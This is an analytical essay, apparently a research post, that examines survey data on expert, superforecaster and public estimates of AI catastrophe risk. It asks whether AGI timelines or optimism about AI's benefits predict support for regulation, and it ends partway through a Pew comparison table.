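| When the first such harm occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
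| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, although medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median total. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Some of these harms would leave billions of people alive, so the similar totals don't show that the groups agree about extinction in the long run.

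### A low estimate can still be too high

Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worrying. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because either was far too high. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the other group's was 32%.

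A 1% chance of losing 60% of the world's 8 billion people amounts to 48 million expected deaths. The earlier formula for the value of a safety measure gives the concerned group 32 times as much reason to act as the sceptics, but a research programme or a testing requirement could easily be worth its cost to both groups. They would be more likely to disagree about a long pause, which costs far more.

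Only a few participants made such remarks, and the study didn't ask everyone which policies they supported. But the remarks show how a survey might find a huge difference in risk estimates and very little difference in support for the cheaper measures.

### Asking people to assume faster progress

If timelines drove the disagreement, forecasters told to assume the same rate of progress should give similar risk estimates. METR and the institute tested this in a 2025 pilot with eight experts and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that, during some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The pilot measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were more computing power. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outdo human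 researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement about speed disappeared.

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences. Participants also forecast four extreme events, which included world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so they remained far apart. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they doubted that even AGI would cause such upheaval, because of physical obstacles and human intervention. With only 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude, the exact medians are unreliable, but the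 pattern is the same as in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys much larger groups of experts, superforecasters and members of the US public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier wave, in which experts and superforecasters tended to predict similar levels of progress. Where they differed, experts usually predicted more progress.

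In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, superforecasters had slightly shorter timelines than experts. AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

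Those years are earlier than timelines in the usual sense because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. On that condition, experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. That is more than 20 years later than the median at the Summit on Existential Security, though the Summit defined AGI differently.

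Of the panel's three groups, those that expected capable AI sooner were more optimistic about it. The first column below shows when each group's median member expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The next two show the share of each group who expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, and the group's median estimate of the chance of a serious AI-driven accident or attack by 2050, meaning one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The last column comes from the panel's ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

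| Group | Eight-hour software tasks | Expect a positive effect | Chance of a serious harm event by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 70% | 70% |
| Experts | 2030 | 58% | 62% |
| Public | 2037 | 42% | 35% |

Superforecasters were the most hopeful about AI overall and also the most likely to expect it to cause serious harm. The three groups differ in many other ways, so their averages can't show whether timelines explain either difference. The averages do show that a group can expect fast progress and accidents and still think AI will be good on balance.

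### One person, two speeds

Panellists in the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, also gave estimates for larger catastrophes, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They considered a scenario of slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and one of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

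| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters judged a catastrophe by 2100 to be five times as likely if AI progress is rapid. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave policymakers and society less time to adapt. These answers directly support the first step in the usual account, that expecting AGI sooner leads people to estimate a higher risk.

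A correlation across people couldn't have shown whether timelines themselves affect risk estimates, because people with short timelines may also differ from others in profession, temperament and social circle, any of which could affect their estimates. These stay the same when one person estimates the risk for both speeds of AI progress.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk estimate |
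|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 80% | 20% | 22% | 21.6% |
| Tom | 20% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |

Almost all of Lena and Tom's disagreement is about how dangerous AI is at any given speed. If Tom came to share Lena's forecast of faster progress, his risk estimate would rise only to 4.2%. An ordinary survey would show that Lena expects faster progress and sees 12 times as much risk, which would look like strong evidence that timelines matter.

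Going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress multiplies the median expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by five, but the two sides' estimates in 2023 differed by a factor of about 170. The studies define catastrophe differently, so the comparison is rough, but a fivefold effect is much too small to account for most of that gap. Most changes in forecasts are also smaller. If only these two scenarios were possible, someone with the median expert's estimates who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise their overall estimate of the risk from 3.6% to 6.8%.

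People may not react to real events as they predict they will. In 2023, concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered those estimates because policymakers were paying attention. Panellists who see slow and rapid scenarios together may also feel they ought to give a higher figure for the rapid one.

The panel's questions also measure beliefs about risk, not support for safety measures. The closest question in the ninth wave was whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance. Someone could give that answer whether they supported or opposed such a restriction.

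### Criticism of the panel's scenarios

The panel's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened.

The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can be quite different from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share to expect is then 23% × 90% + 77% × 20%, or about 36%. Many panellists probably gave the probability instead of the expected share, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. Nobody can tell which of the two a given answer represents.

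The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It said the mistake didn't affect the report's main findings. It defended the design by saying that it can check a prediction about the panel's votes in 2030, while people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. titotal agreed that one flawed question didn't invalidate the rest, but would have asked directly for the scenario's probability and added a separate question that the institute could score.

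This error affects estimates of how likely each scenario is, but not the risk estimates in the ninth wave, for which panellists assumed that a scenario had come about. A commenter on titotal's post raised a different objection that could affect those risk estimates, which is that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. If the commenter is right, the panel compared fast progress with moderate progress and left out a world in which AI stalls, and the full effect of speed on risk could be more than fivefold.

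## Whether members of the public who expect AGI soon want more regulation

No published survey of the general public appears to report whether people who expect AGI soon want more regulation than those who expect it later. Two research groups asked Americans for forecasts and for their views on restricting or developing AI, but compared those views with other beliefs instead. Both found that these views were closely linked to how much harm people expected from AI.

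### Short timelines in 2018

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, a lower bar than the AI Impacts surveys, which specified "every task". According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, the median respondent saw a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the public's forecast reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

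Americans were split on whether anyone should build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), with 31% in favour, 27% against, 29% neutral and 12% unsure. Their support was strongly correlated (0.69) with how good or bad they expected HLMI to be for humanity in the long run, so the expected outcome accounted for nearly half the variation in support. Many people may treat whether HLMI will be good and whether to build it as almost the same question.

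When people expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has no obvious bearing on whether they support developing it. Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents to suppose that HLMI could be developed "one day", and someone who expects it to be a disaster can oppose it whether they expect it in 2028 or 2068. The published results don't relate support to forecast dates. The appendix breaks the forecasts down by demographic group, then uses demographics and support for AI in general to predict support for HLMI.

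People with degrees in computer science or engineering allow a rough comparison, because they expected HLMI somewhat later than everyone else, giving a median chance of 73% by 2068 compared with 88%. If expecting HLMI later made people more relaxed about it, these graduates should have been more supportive of developing it. After Zhang and Dafoe controlled for programming experience, income and other characteristics, the graduates' support was almost the same as other people's. There were only 195 graduates, so a modest difference in either direction is possible. Controlling for programming experience may also hide part of a difference, because people with that experience were clearly more supportive and many of the graduates must have had it.

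Americans in 2018 expected HLMI within about a decade, but they worried more about other risks, such as terrorism and natural disasters. On average, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% likelihood, the joint lowest of the 15 global risks they rated, and they expected only a failure to address climate change to have a smaller impact. Yet 82% agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed.

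Respondents may not have thought much about the dates they gave. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about AI's effect on jobs, randomly specifying a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. The answers barely differed. Some people may have expected the same effect over every period, but others probably paid little attention to the timescale.

### Dates and bans in the AIMS surveys

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys of American adults. It surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021 and another 1,169 in spring 2023. A supplementary survey of 1,099 people that summer focused on AI safety and chatbots.

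In 2023, respondents' median estimates were two years until the first AGI and five years until both the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. The institute left all three terms undefined to see how people understood them. Most definitions of AGI require at least human-level ability, yet the median estimate for AGI was three years earlier than for human-level AI. Many respondents probably pictured something weaker, perhaps a more versatile chatbot. Two years is a short timeline, but it is hard to say what these people thought would happen in 2025.

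Survey respondents can give much later dates when the technology is described concretely. A Swedish survey asked about computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and many respondents thought these were more than 20 years away, according to *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Swedes don't seem to want less oversight, though. In an earlier Eurobarometer survey, which GovAI compares with its own results, 93% of Swedes agreed that robots and AI need careful management, 11 points more than in the United States. The surveys are years apart and the two countries differ in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that people can expect advanced AI later and still want at least as much control over it.

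Support for restrictions in the 2023 AIMS surveys was high, as Sentience Institute figures show.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | 71% |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 71% |
| A six-month pause on AI development | 69% |
| A global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64% |
| A ban on developing smarter-than-human AGI | 63% |

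Some of this support is weak. When the institute reversed the statement about regulation, 37% agreed that they opposed government regulation that slows AI. If both figures cover the whole sample, they add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents agreed with both statements. This is common in surveys because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read.

The other questions in a survey can also affect people's answers. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 61.5% of people in the main 2023 survey supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pain and pleasure, compared with 69.5% in the supplementary survey. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and public opinion is unlikely to have moved so far in the few weeks between the surveys. The supplementary survey's many questions about AI risk may have made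 people warier.

### Two majorities in one survey

The Sentience Institute's surveys show that many people expect AGI soon and that most people support restrictions. However, these could be different people, so the figures don't establish the institute's claim that short timelines mean more public support for laws on AI.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people when they expect AGI and whether they want a strict law on AI.

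| | Want the law | Don't want it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI within five years | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Expect it later or never | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Support for the law is 60% both among people who expect AGI within five years and among those who don't, so the correlation is zero. A newspaper could still accurately report that 60% of people expect AGI within five years and 60% want the law. But these figures give no reason to expect support to fall if everyone in the first group changed their forecast to 2060.

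Very different tables can have these same totals, and a pollster would report the same two majorities for each. If all 600 people who expect AGI soon wanted the law and nobody else did, the correlation would be 1. If the law's supporters were instead 200 of the people who expect AGI soon and all 400 of those who expect it later, support would be 33% in the first group and 100% in the second, and the correlation would be −0.67.

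About half of AIMS respondents expected AGI within two years, and 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AGI. These two figures alone don't show whether people who expected AGI sooner were more likely to support the ban. Support among those who expected it within two years could be anywhere from 26% to 100%, and the correlation between expecting AGI that soon and supporting the ban could be anywhere from −0.77 to 0.77.

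The institute may still be right, and its claim would be easy to check. The raw data are public, and a sample of 1,099 gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.09. But because the survey didn't define AGI, people who took it to mean a better chatbot may have given early dates without expecting anything dangerous. The answers about human-level AI and superintelligence would be a better test than those about AGI.

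Changes over time give the institute's argument some support. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner, and support for banning sentience-related technologies rose. Among AI researchers, though, forecasts and support for safety research mostly changed in different years. ChatGPT also came out between the two AIMS surveys, and people came to feel more threatened by AI. ChatGPT could have shortened people's timelines and increased their support for bans without the shorter timelines causing the increased support. The institute also surveyed different people in 2023, so nobody can check whether the people whose forecasts changed were the same ones who became more supportive.

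### Which beliefs predict support for slowing or banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed analysis of the AIMS data, uses the 2023 supplementary survey to examine whether fear and trust predict support for two kinds of policy. It measures support for slowing AI by averaging people's answers about public campaigns and government regulation, and support for bans by averaging their answers about smarter-than-human AGI, large data centres and sentient AI.

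The measure of perceived risk combined four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the others were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. None of the statements includes a date, so someone who expects the harm in 2090 could agree as strongly as someone who expects it in 2027.

Bullock and colleagues then used regression to estimate how support varies with each belief among people who are alike in the other beliefs and in age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and exposure to AI. Each coefficient below is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the belief.

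| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Expected arrival of AGI | Not in the model | Not in the model |

On the survey's seven-point scales, people whose perceived risk was 1.6 points higher scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and almost 1 point higher on support for bans. Demographics and exposure to AI accounted for 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28% for slowing AI and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46% for both.

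Trust in government by itself was almost uncorrelated with support for slowing AI (*r* = −0.05). But people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (*r* = 0.50), and people who trust the companies see less need to restrain them. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI. Similarly, if people who follow AI enthusiastically tend to expect AGI soon, their enthusiasm could hide a link between short timelines and wanting regulation.

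The link between perceived risk and support may also be weaker than it looks. Respondents mostly answered both sets of questions on the same scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so anyone who tends to agree with everything would score high on both. A check by Bullock and colleagues suggested this problem was not severe, but they say the check can't rule it out. They also say their data can't show what causes what. A person who already dislikes AI companies might support a ban first and then readily agree that AI is dangerous.

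A rough estimate suggests that expected dates are only weakly linked to support. Without adjustment for other beliefs, the correlation between perceived risk and support for slowing AI was 0.60. Suppose the correlation between expected date and perceived risk among the public were −0.25, as it was for risk estimates at the Summit on Existential Security. If dates affected support only through perceived risk, the correlation between date and support would be −0.25 × 0.60, or −0.15. Expected dates would then account for about 2% of the variation in support. Researchers would almost certainly detect a link of that size in the AIMS sample, but politicians and campaigners would hardly notice it.

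Other surveys don't ask about dates at all. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) began by asking people whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences were and whether it required regulation, but not when advanced AI would arrive.

The US public favored immediate regulation of AI that has subjective experience over waiting until such systems exist or soon will. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the public's average ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, as 0.81 for regulating now and 0.01 for waiting. AI researchers were lukewarm about both, at −0.09 and −0.10. Members of the public who thought such systems were far off had the most reason to prefer waiting, but waiting wasn't popular overall. The averages can't show whether people who wanted rules now did so because they thought such systems were close.

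### Polls in autumn 2026

Three national polls in September 2026 found that Americans were worried about AI and wanted its development to slow down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

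CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans wanted slower AI development but not a halt, and that most of them worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC research centre, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

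People who say AI is developing "too quickly" are comparing how fast they think it is moving with how fast they want it to move, not predicting when AGI will arrive. A teacher who expects AGI in 2070 might still say AI is developing too quickly because pupils are already using chatbots to cheat.

The rise to 64% from earlier surveys is also smaller than it seems. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, but 19% were uncertain. Among people who gave an opinion, the share was about 60% in 2023 and 66% in 2026. The pollsters and wording differed, so the six-point gap might not be a real change.

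Some people want AI safety rules without fearing human extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 14% were opposed or gave no opinion. On a separate question, 25% were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about human survival. Even if everyone in the 14% belonged to this unconcerned group, the remaining 11% of respondents would be unconcerned people who supported the standards. So at least 44% of the unconcerned group supported them, and the true share could be much higher.

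Respondents may have had many other reasons to support regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the AIMS data, people who distrusted AI companies were more likely to want AI slowed down. The Quinnipiac poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which could have increased support for regulation without changing when people expected AGI.

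Support is lower when a question gives a reason to oppose regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. A question like that would be more useful than Quinnipiac's for testing whether timelines matter, because when 86% of people agree, those with short and long timelines can't differ much.

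None of the three September polls appears to break its results down by how soon people expect AGI or how fast they expect AI to progress. Pollsters usually compare political parties and age groups instead. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers a survey from that summer, also compares people by how much they use AI. In a March 2026 CBS News poll, people who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it. This is another link between expected harm and support for regulation, but it doesn't show whether support varies with how soon people expect AGI.

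Democrats and Republicans can differ considerably on AI for reasons that probably have little to do with when they expect AGI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, although similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control. Three years earlier, Bullock and colleagues had found that conservatives were slightly more likely to support bans on advanced AI, before controlling for trust and perceived risk. The questions differ, but a plausible explanation is that people's views on AI depend partly on their views of whoever is in power. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

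In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is the closest recent polling comes to a forecast. In the same month, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025, according to the poll's trend figures. Again, these are two majorities in one sample, so they don't show whether the people surprised by AI's progress were more likely to want regulation. Someone can also be surprised by its progress and still think AGI is decades away.

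Public demand for regulation rose slightly while, over roughly the same period, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved two years further into the future. Few members of the public follow Metaculus, and the public's own timelines may well have shortened as AI surprised people. But a politician who used expert forecasts to predict what voters wanted would have wrongly expected demand for regulation to fall.

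## Whether people who see great benefits in AI want more or less regulation

Someone who thinks AI has great potential may want more regulation, because a powerful technology can do a lot of damage, or less, because rules may delay medical cures and economic growth. Their view should depend on how much harm they expect from AI and how much of the benefit they think a rule would delay or prevent.

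Suppose four people are considering a rule that companies must test AI systems before releasing them. They agree that the rule would prevent 20% of the harm AI does each year, reduce AI's benefits by 5% and cost $1 billion a year to run. They disagree only about what AI will do. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Person | Benefits of AI | Harm from AI | Harm prevented | Benefits lost | Value of the rule |
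|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hugo | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 | +4 |
| Wes | 100 | 5 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| Mira | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | +8.5 |

Hugo and Wes expect equally large benefits from AI, but Hugo should support the rule and Wes should oppose it. Wes reasons like accelerationists such as Marc Andreessen. The two would probably fall in the same group on a survey question about AI's "potential".

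Wes's opposition also depends on the kind of rule. If a rule left AI's benefits intact, as a requirement to label AI-generated videos might, its value to him would be zero instead of −$5 billion. Enthusiasts therefore have much more reason to object to delays than to labeling requirements.

### Enthusiasts in American surveys

A survey of 2,122 American adults, published by Johns Hopkins University researchers in June 2026, found strong support for rules on how organisations use AI. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), 79% wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medical and mental health care, and 76% wanted one in legal proceedings. Three-quarters wanted to be told when they were interacting with AI, and 68% wanted labels on AI-generated images and video. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, was surprised that daily users and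 people with a positive view of AI "also want regulation".

Most of these rules would barely limit the benefits that enthusiasts expect from AI. A patient who insists on seeing a doctor doesn't stop anyone else from using an AI diagnosis, and a label on a video doesn't slow down medical research. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether enthusiasts would accept a rule that held back more powerful systems.

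Enthusiasts can want regulation but want it less than other people do. Two other American surveys from 2026 allow that comparison. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people wanted more or less regulation of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports whether people thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and what effect they expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years. The centre repeated both questions that summer.

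| Survey | Measure | Enthusiasts or users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation | People who love AI: 57% | All adults: 66% |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation | Frequent users: 62% | All adults: 66% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Government has done too little | Expect very positive effects: 43% | Expect very negative effects: 83% |
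| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little | Heavy users: 63% | Non-users: 71% |

In every row, the more enthusiastic group was less likely to want more regulation. The largest gap, 40 percentage points, is between people with opposite expectations. Only 7% of Annenberg's respondents, about 90 people, expected very positive effects, so the 43% figure for that group has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance.

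Few of these optimists wanted to cut regulation. Just over half (53%) said the government had done about the right amount, which leaves at most about 4% who could have said it had done too much. But The Independent notes that the United States has few guardrails on AI, so those who said in early 2026 that the government had done the right amount were content with light regulation.

Heavy AI use is a poor sign that someone expects great benefits from it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and the same share expected a negative one. The eight-point gap between heavy users and non-users could be due to chance, and non-users were more likely to say the government had done *too much* (13% compared with 6%). The Johns Hopkins finding about daily users may therefore be weak evidence about optimists.

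People can also hope for a particular benefit from AI without being optimistic about AI in general. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least 22% held both views. Americans in the September CBS News poll wanted slower AI development but were also optimistic about AI's scientific advances.

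Opposition to AI can grow even when people don't become more pessimistic about its effects. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys. Over about four months, the share who opposed new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Data centres can raise local electricity prices regardless of how AI affects the country, so this opposition may have little to do with AI's potential.

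### Hope and fear in the same people

The 2024 Swedish survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* shows how often people combine high hopes for AI with fear of it. The 1,026 respondents said whether they expected AI to cause each of several large changes. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people who tend to give similar answers, the researchers identified three groups. The table shows the probability that a member of each group would expect a given change.

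| Expected change | Optimists (46.7%) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Much higher living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 11% | 65% | about 11% |

We estimated the last figure for sceptics from the survey's totals. The optimists resemble Wes, since they expect large benefits and little harm. Many ambivalents are closer to Hugo, at least on medicine. The sceptics are more like Nadia and mostly expect AI to change little.

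An estimated 28% of the sample expected both medical breakthroughs and uncontrollable superintelligence. We can calculate this by multiplying probabilities within each group, because latent class analysis assumes that within a group, a person's answer to one question doesn't affect the probability of their answer to another. Among ambivalents, the estimate is 81% × 65%, or about 53%. They make up 42.2% of the sample, so they contribute about 22 percentage points to the total. Optimists add about 5 points and sceptics less than 1.

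By the same method, about 81% of people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence also expected medical breakthroughs, compared with 84% of those who didn't expect it. The gap was larger for higher living standards, which about 34% of the first group expected, compared with 44% of the second. People's answers about medical benefits would therefore barely help predict whether they fear advanced AI, while their answers about living standards would help a little.

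People who expected the benefits early also tended to expect the dangers early. Among those who gave dates for both, the expected dates of higher living standards and uncontrollable superintelligence had a correlation of 0.53. For medical breakthroughs and superintelligence, it was 0.42. Some people may simply give early dates for everything. But if a survey found that people with short timelines wanted more regulation, it could hardly be because they expected only harm to come soon.

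Respondents who rated their knowledge of AI as good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but they were not significantly more likely to be optimists rather than ambivalents. Self-rated knowledge was therefore associated with expecting AI to matter, but not clearly with expecting it to be safe. The survey had no questions about policy, so it doesn't show whether the ambivalents wanted stricter rules than the optimists.

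### Fear predicts how strict people want the rules to be

A German survey from June 2023 did ask about policy. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed its telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over. They built a Bayesian network, a model of which answers depend directly on which others, and used it to calculate how knowing one answer changes the probability of another.

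About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Believing that AI would make everyday life easier accounted for almost half the variation in whether people saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both, but for none of the variation in whether they wanted legal requirements. People's views of the EU's planned AI rules accounted for 33% of that variation, more than any other factor. Among those who thought the rules too strict, 73% still wanted some legal requirements, compared with 93% of those who thought them not strict enough.

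Fear of uncontrollable AI was closely linked to the view that the EU's rules were too weak. By the network's estimates, 48% of people who strongly agreed that they feared it thought the rules were not strict enough, 35% thought they were appropriate, 9% thought they were too strict and 8% didn't know. In the network, fear affects support for legal requirements almost entirely through these views. We can therefore estimate support among these fearful people by averaging the four groups' support, weighted by their shares, which gives about 91%. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

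| Belief | EU rules not strict enough | Expected support for legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly fears uncontrollable AI | 48% | 91% |
| Strongly rejects that fear | 17% | 88% |
| Strongly disagrees that AI will make life easier | 39% | 90% |
| Strongly agrees that AI will make life easier | 26% | 90% |

Nearly all Germans want some law on AI, whether they fear the technology or are optimistic about it. These attitudes have more effect on how strict they want the law to be, and fear has a larger effect than optimism.

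Among people who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier, 47% also agreed at least somewhat that they feared it would become uncontrollable, compared with 84% of those who strongly disagreed that it would make life easier.

23% of respondents had heard of the EU's rules, but only 8% said they didn't know whether these were strict enough. Many people may have answered based on their general feelings about AI, which would strengthen the link with fear. Cremaschi and colleagues also decided in advance which kinds of answer could influence which others, so the directions of influence in the network are partly assumed.

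### Risk and opportunity on one scale

A larger study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. A regression compared people within each country and adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and income. People who saw AI as a high risk and people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulation. Political ideology and trust in technology companies made no significant difference.

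The link between knowledge and support for regulation is evidence against the idea that people want regulation only because they misunderstand AI. In the German data, feeling well informed accounted for less than 1% of the variation in support for legal requirements, but this measured how much people thought they knew. Three quiz questions are also a crude test of knowledge. One asked respondents to recognise the word "deepfakes", so it may have picked out people who follow news about AI's harms.

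The study is less useful for understanding enthusiasts because it measured risk and opportunity on a single scale, from 1, "always an opportunity", to 7, "always a risk". Wes would choose a low number and Mira a high one. Hugo, who expects great benefits and great harm, would probably choose 4, and so might Nadia, who expects little of either. The regression shows that people who see more risk *than opportunity* want more regulation. It can't show how support for regulation changes when someone expects greater benefits but the same amount of danger.

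Respondents also chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to strengthen people's safety or to promote innovation. The researchers randomly varied this aim, who would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, but these figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%.

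People who saw AI as a risk (5 to 7 on the scale) preferred safety more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity (1 to 3). The researchers left out everyone who chose 4, a group that may have included many of the people with both high hopes and serious fears.

Support for regulation in China averaged 5.59, the highest of any country, but the preference there for safety over innovation was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that Chinese and Indian respondents may value technology-driven growth more. People can therefore want the government to regulate AI partly to speed up its development. Support for regulation counts as support for AI safety only if respondents also say what they want the rules to do.

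### AI experts and the public

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, so if optimism strongly reduced demand for regulation, experts should want much less of it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) presents Pew Research Center surveys of over 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the differences between the two groups in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

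| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
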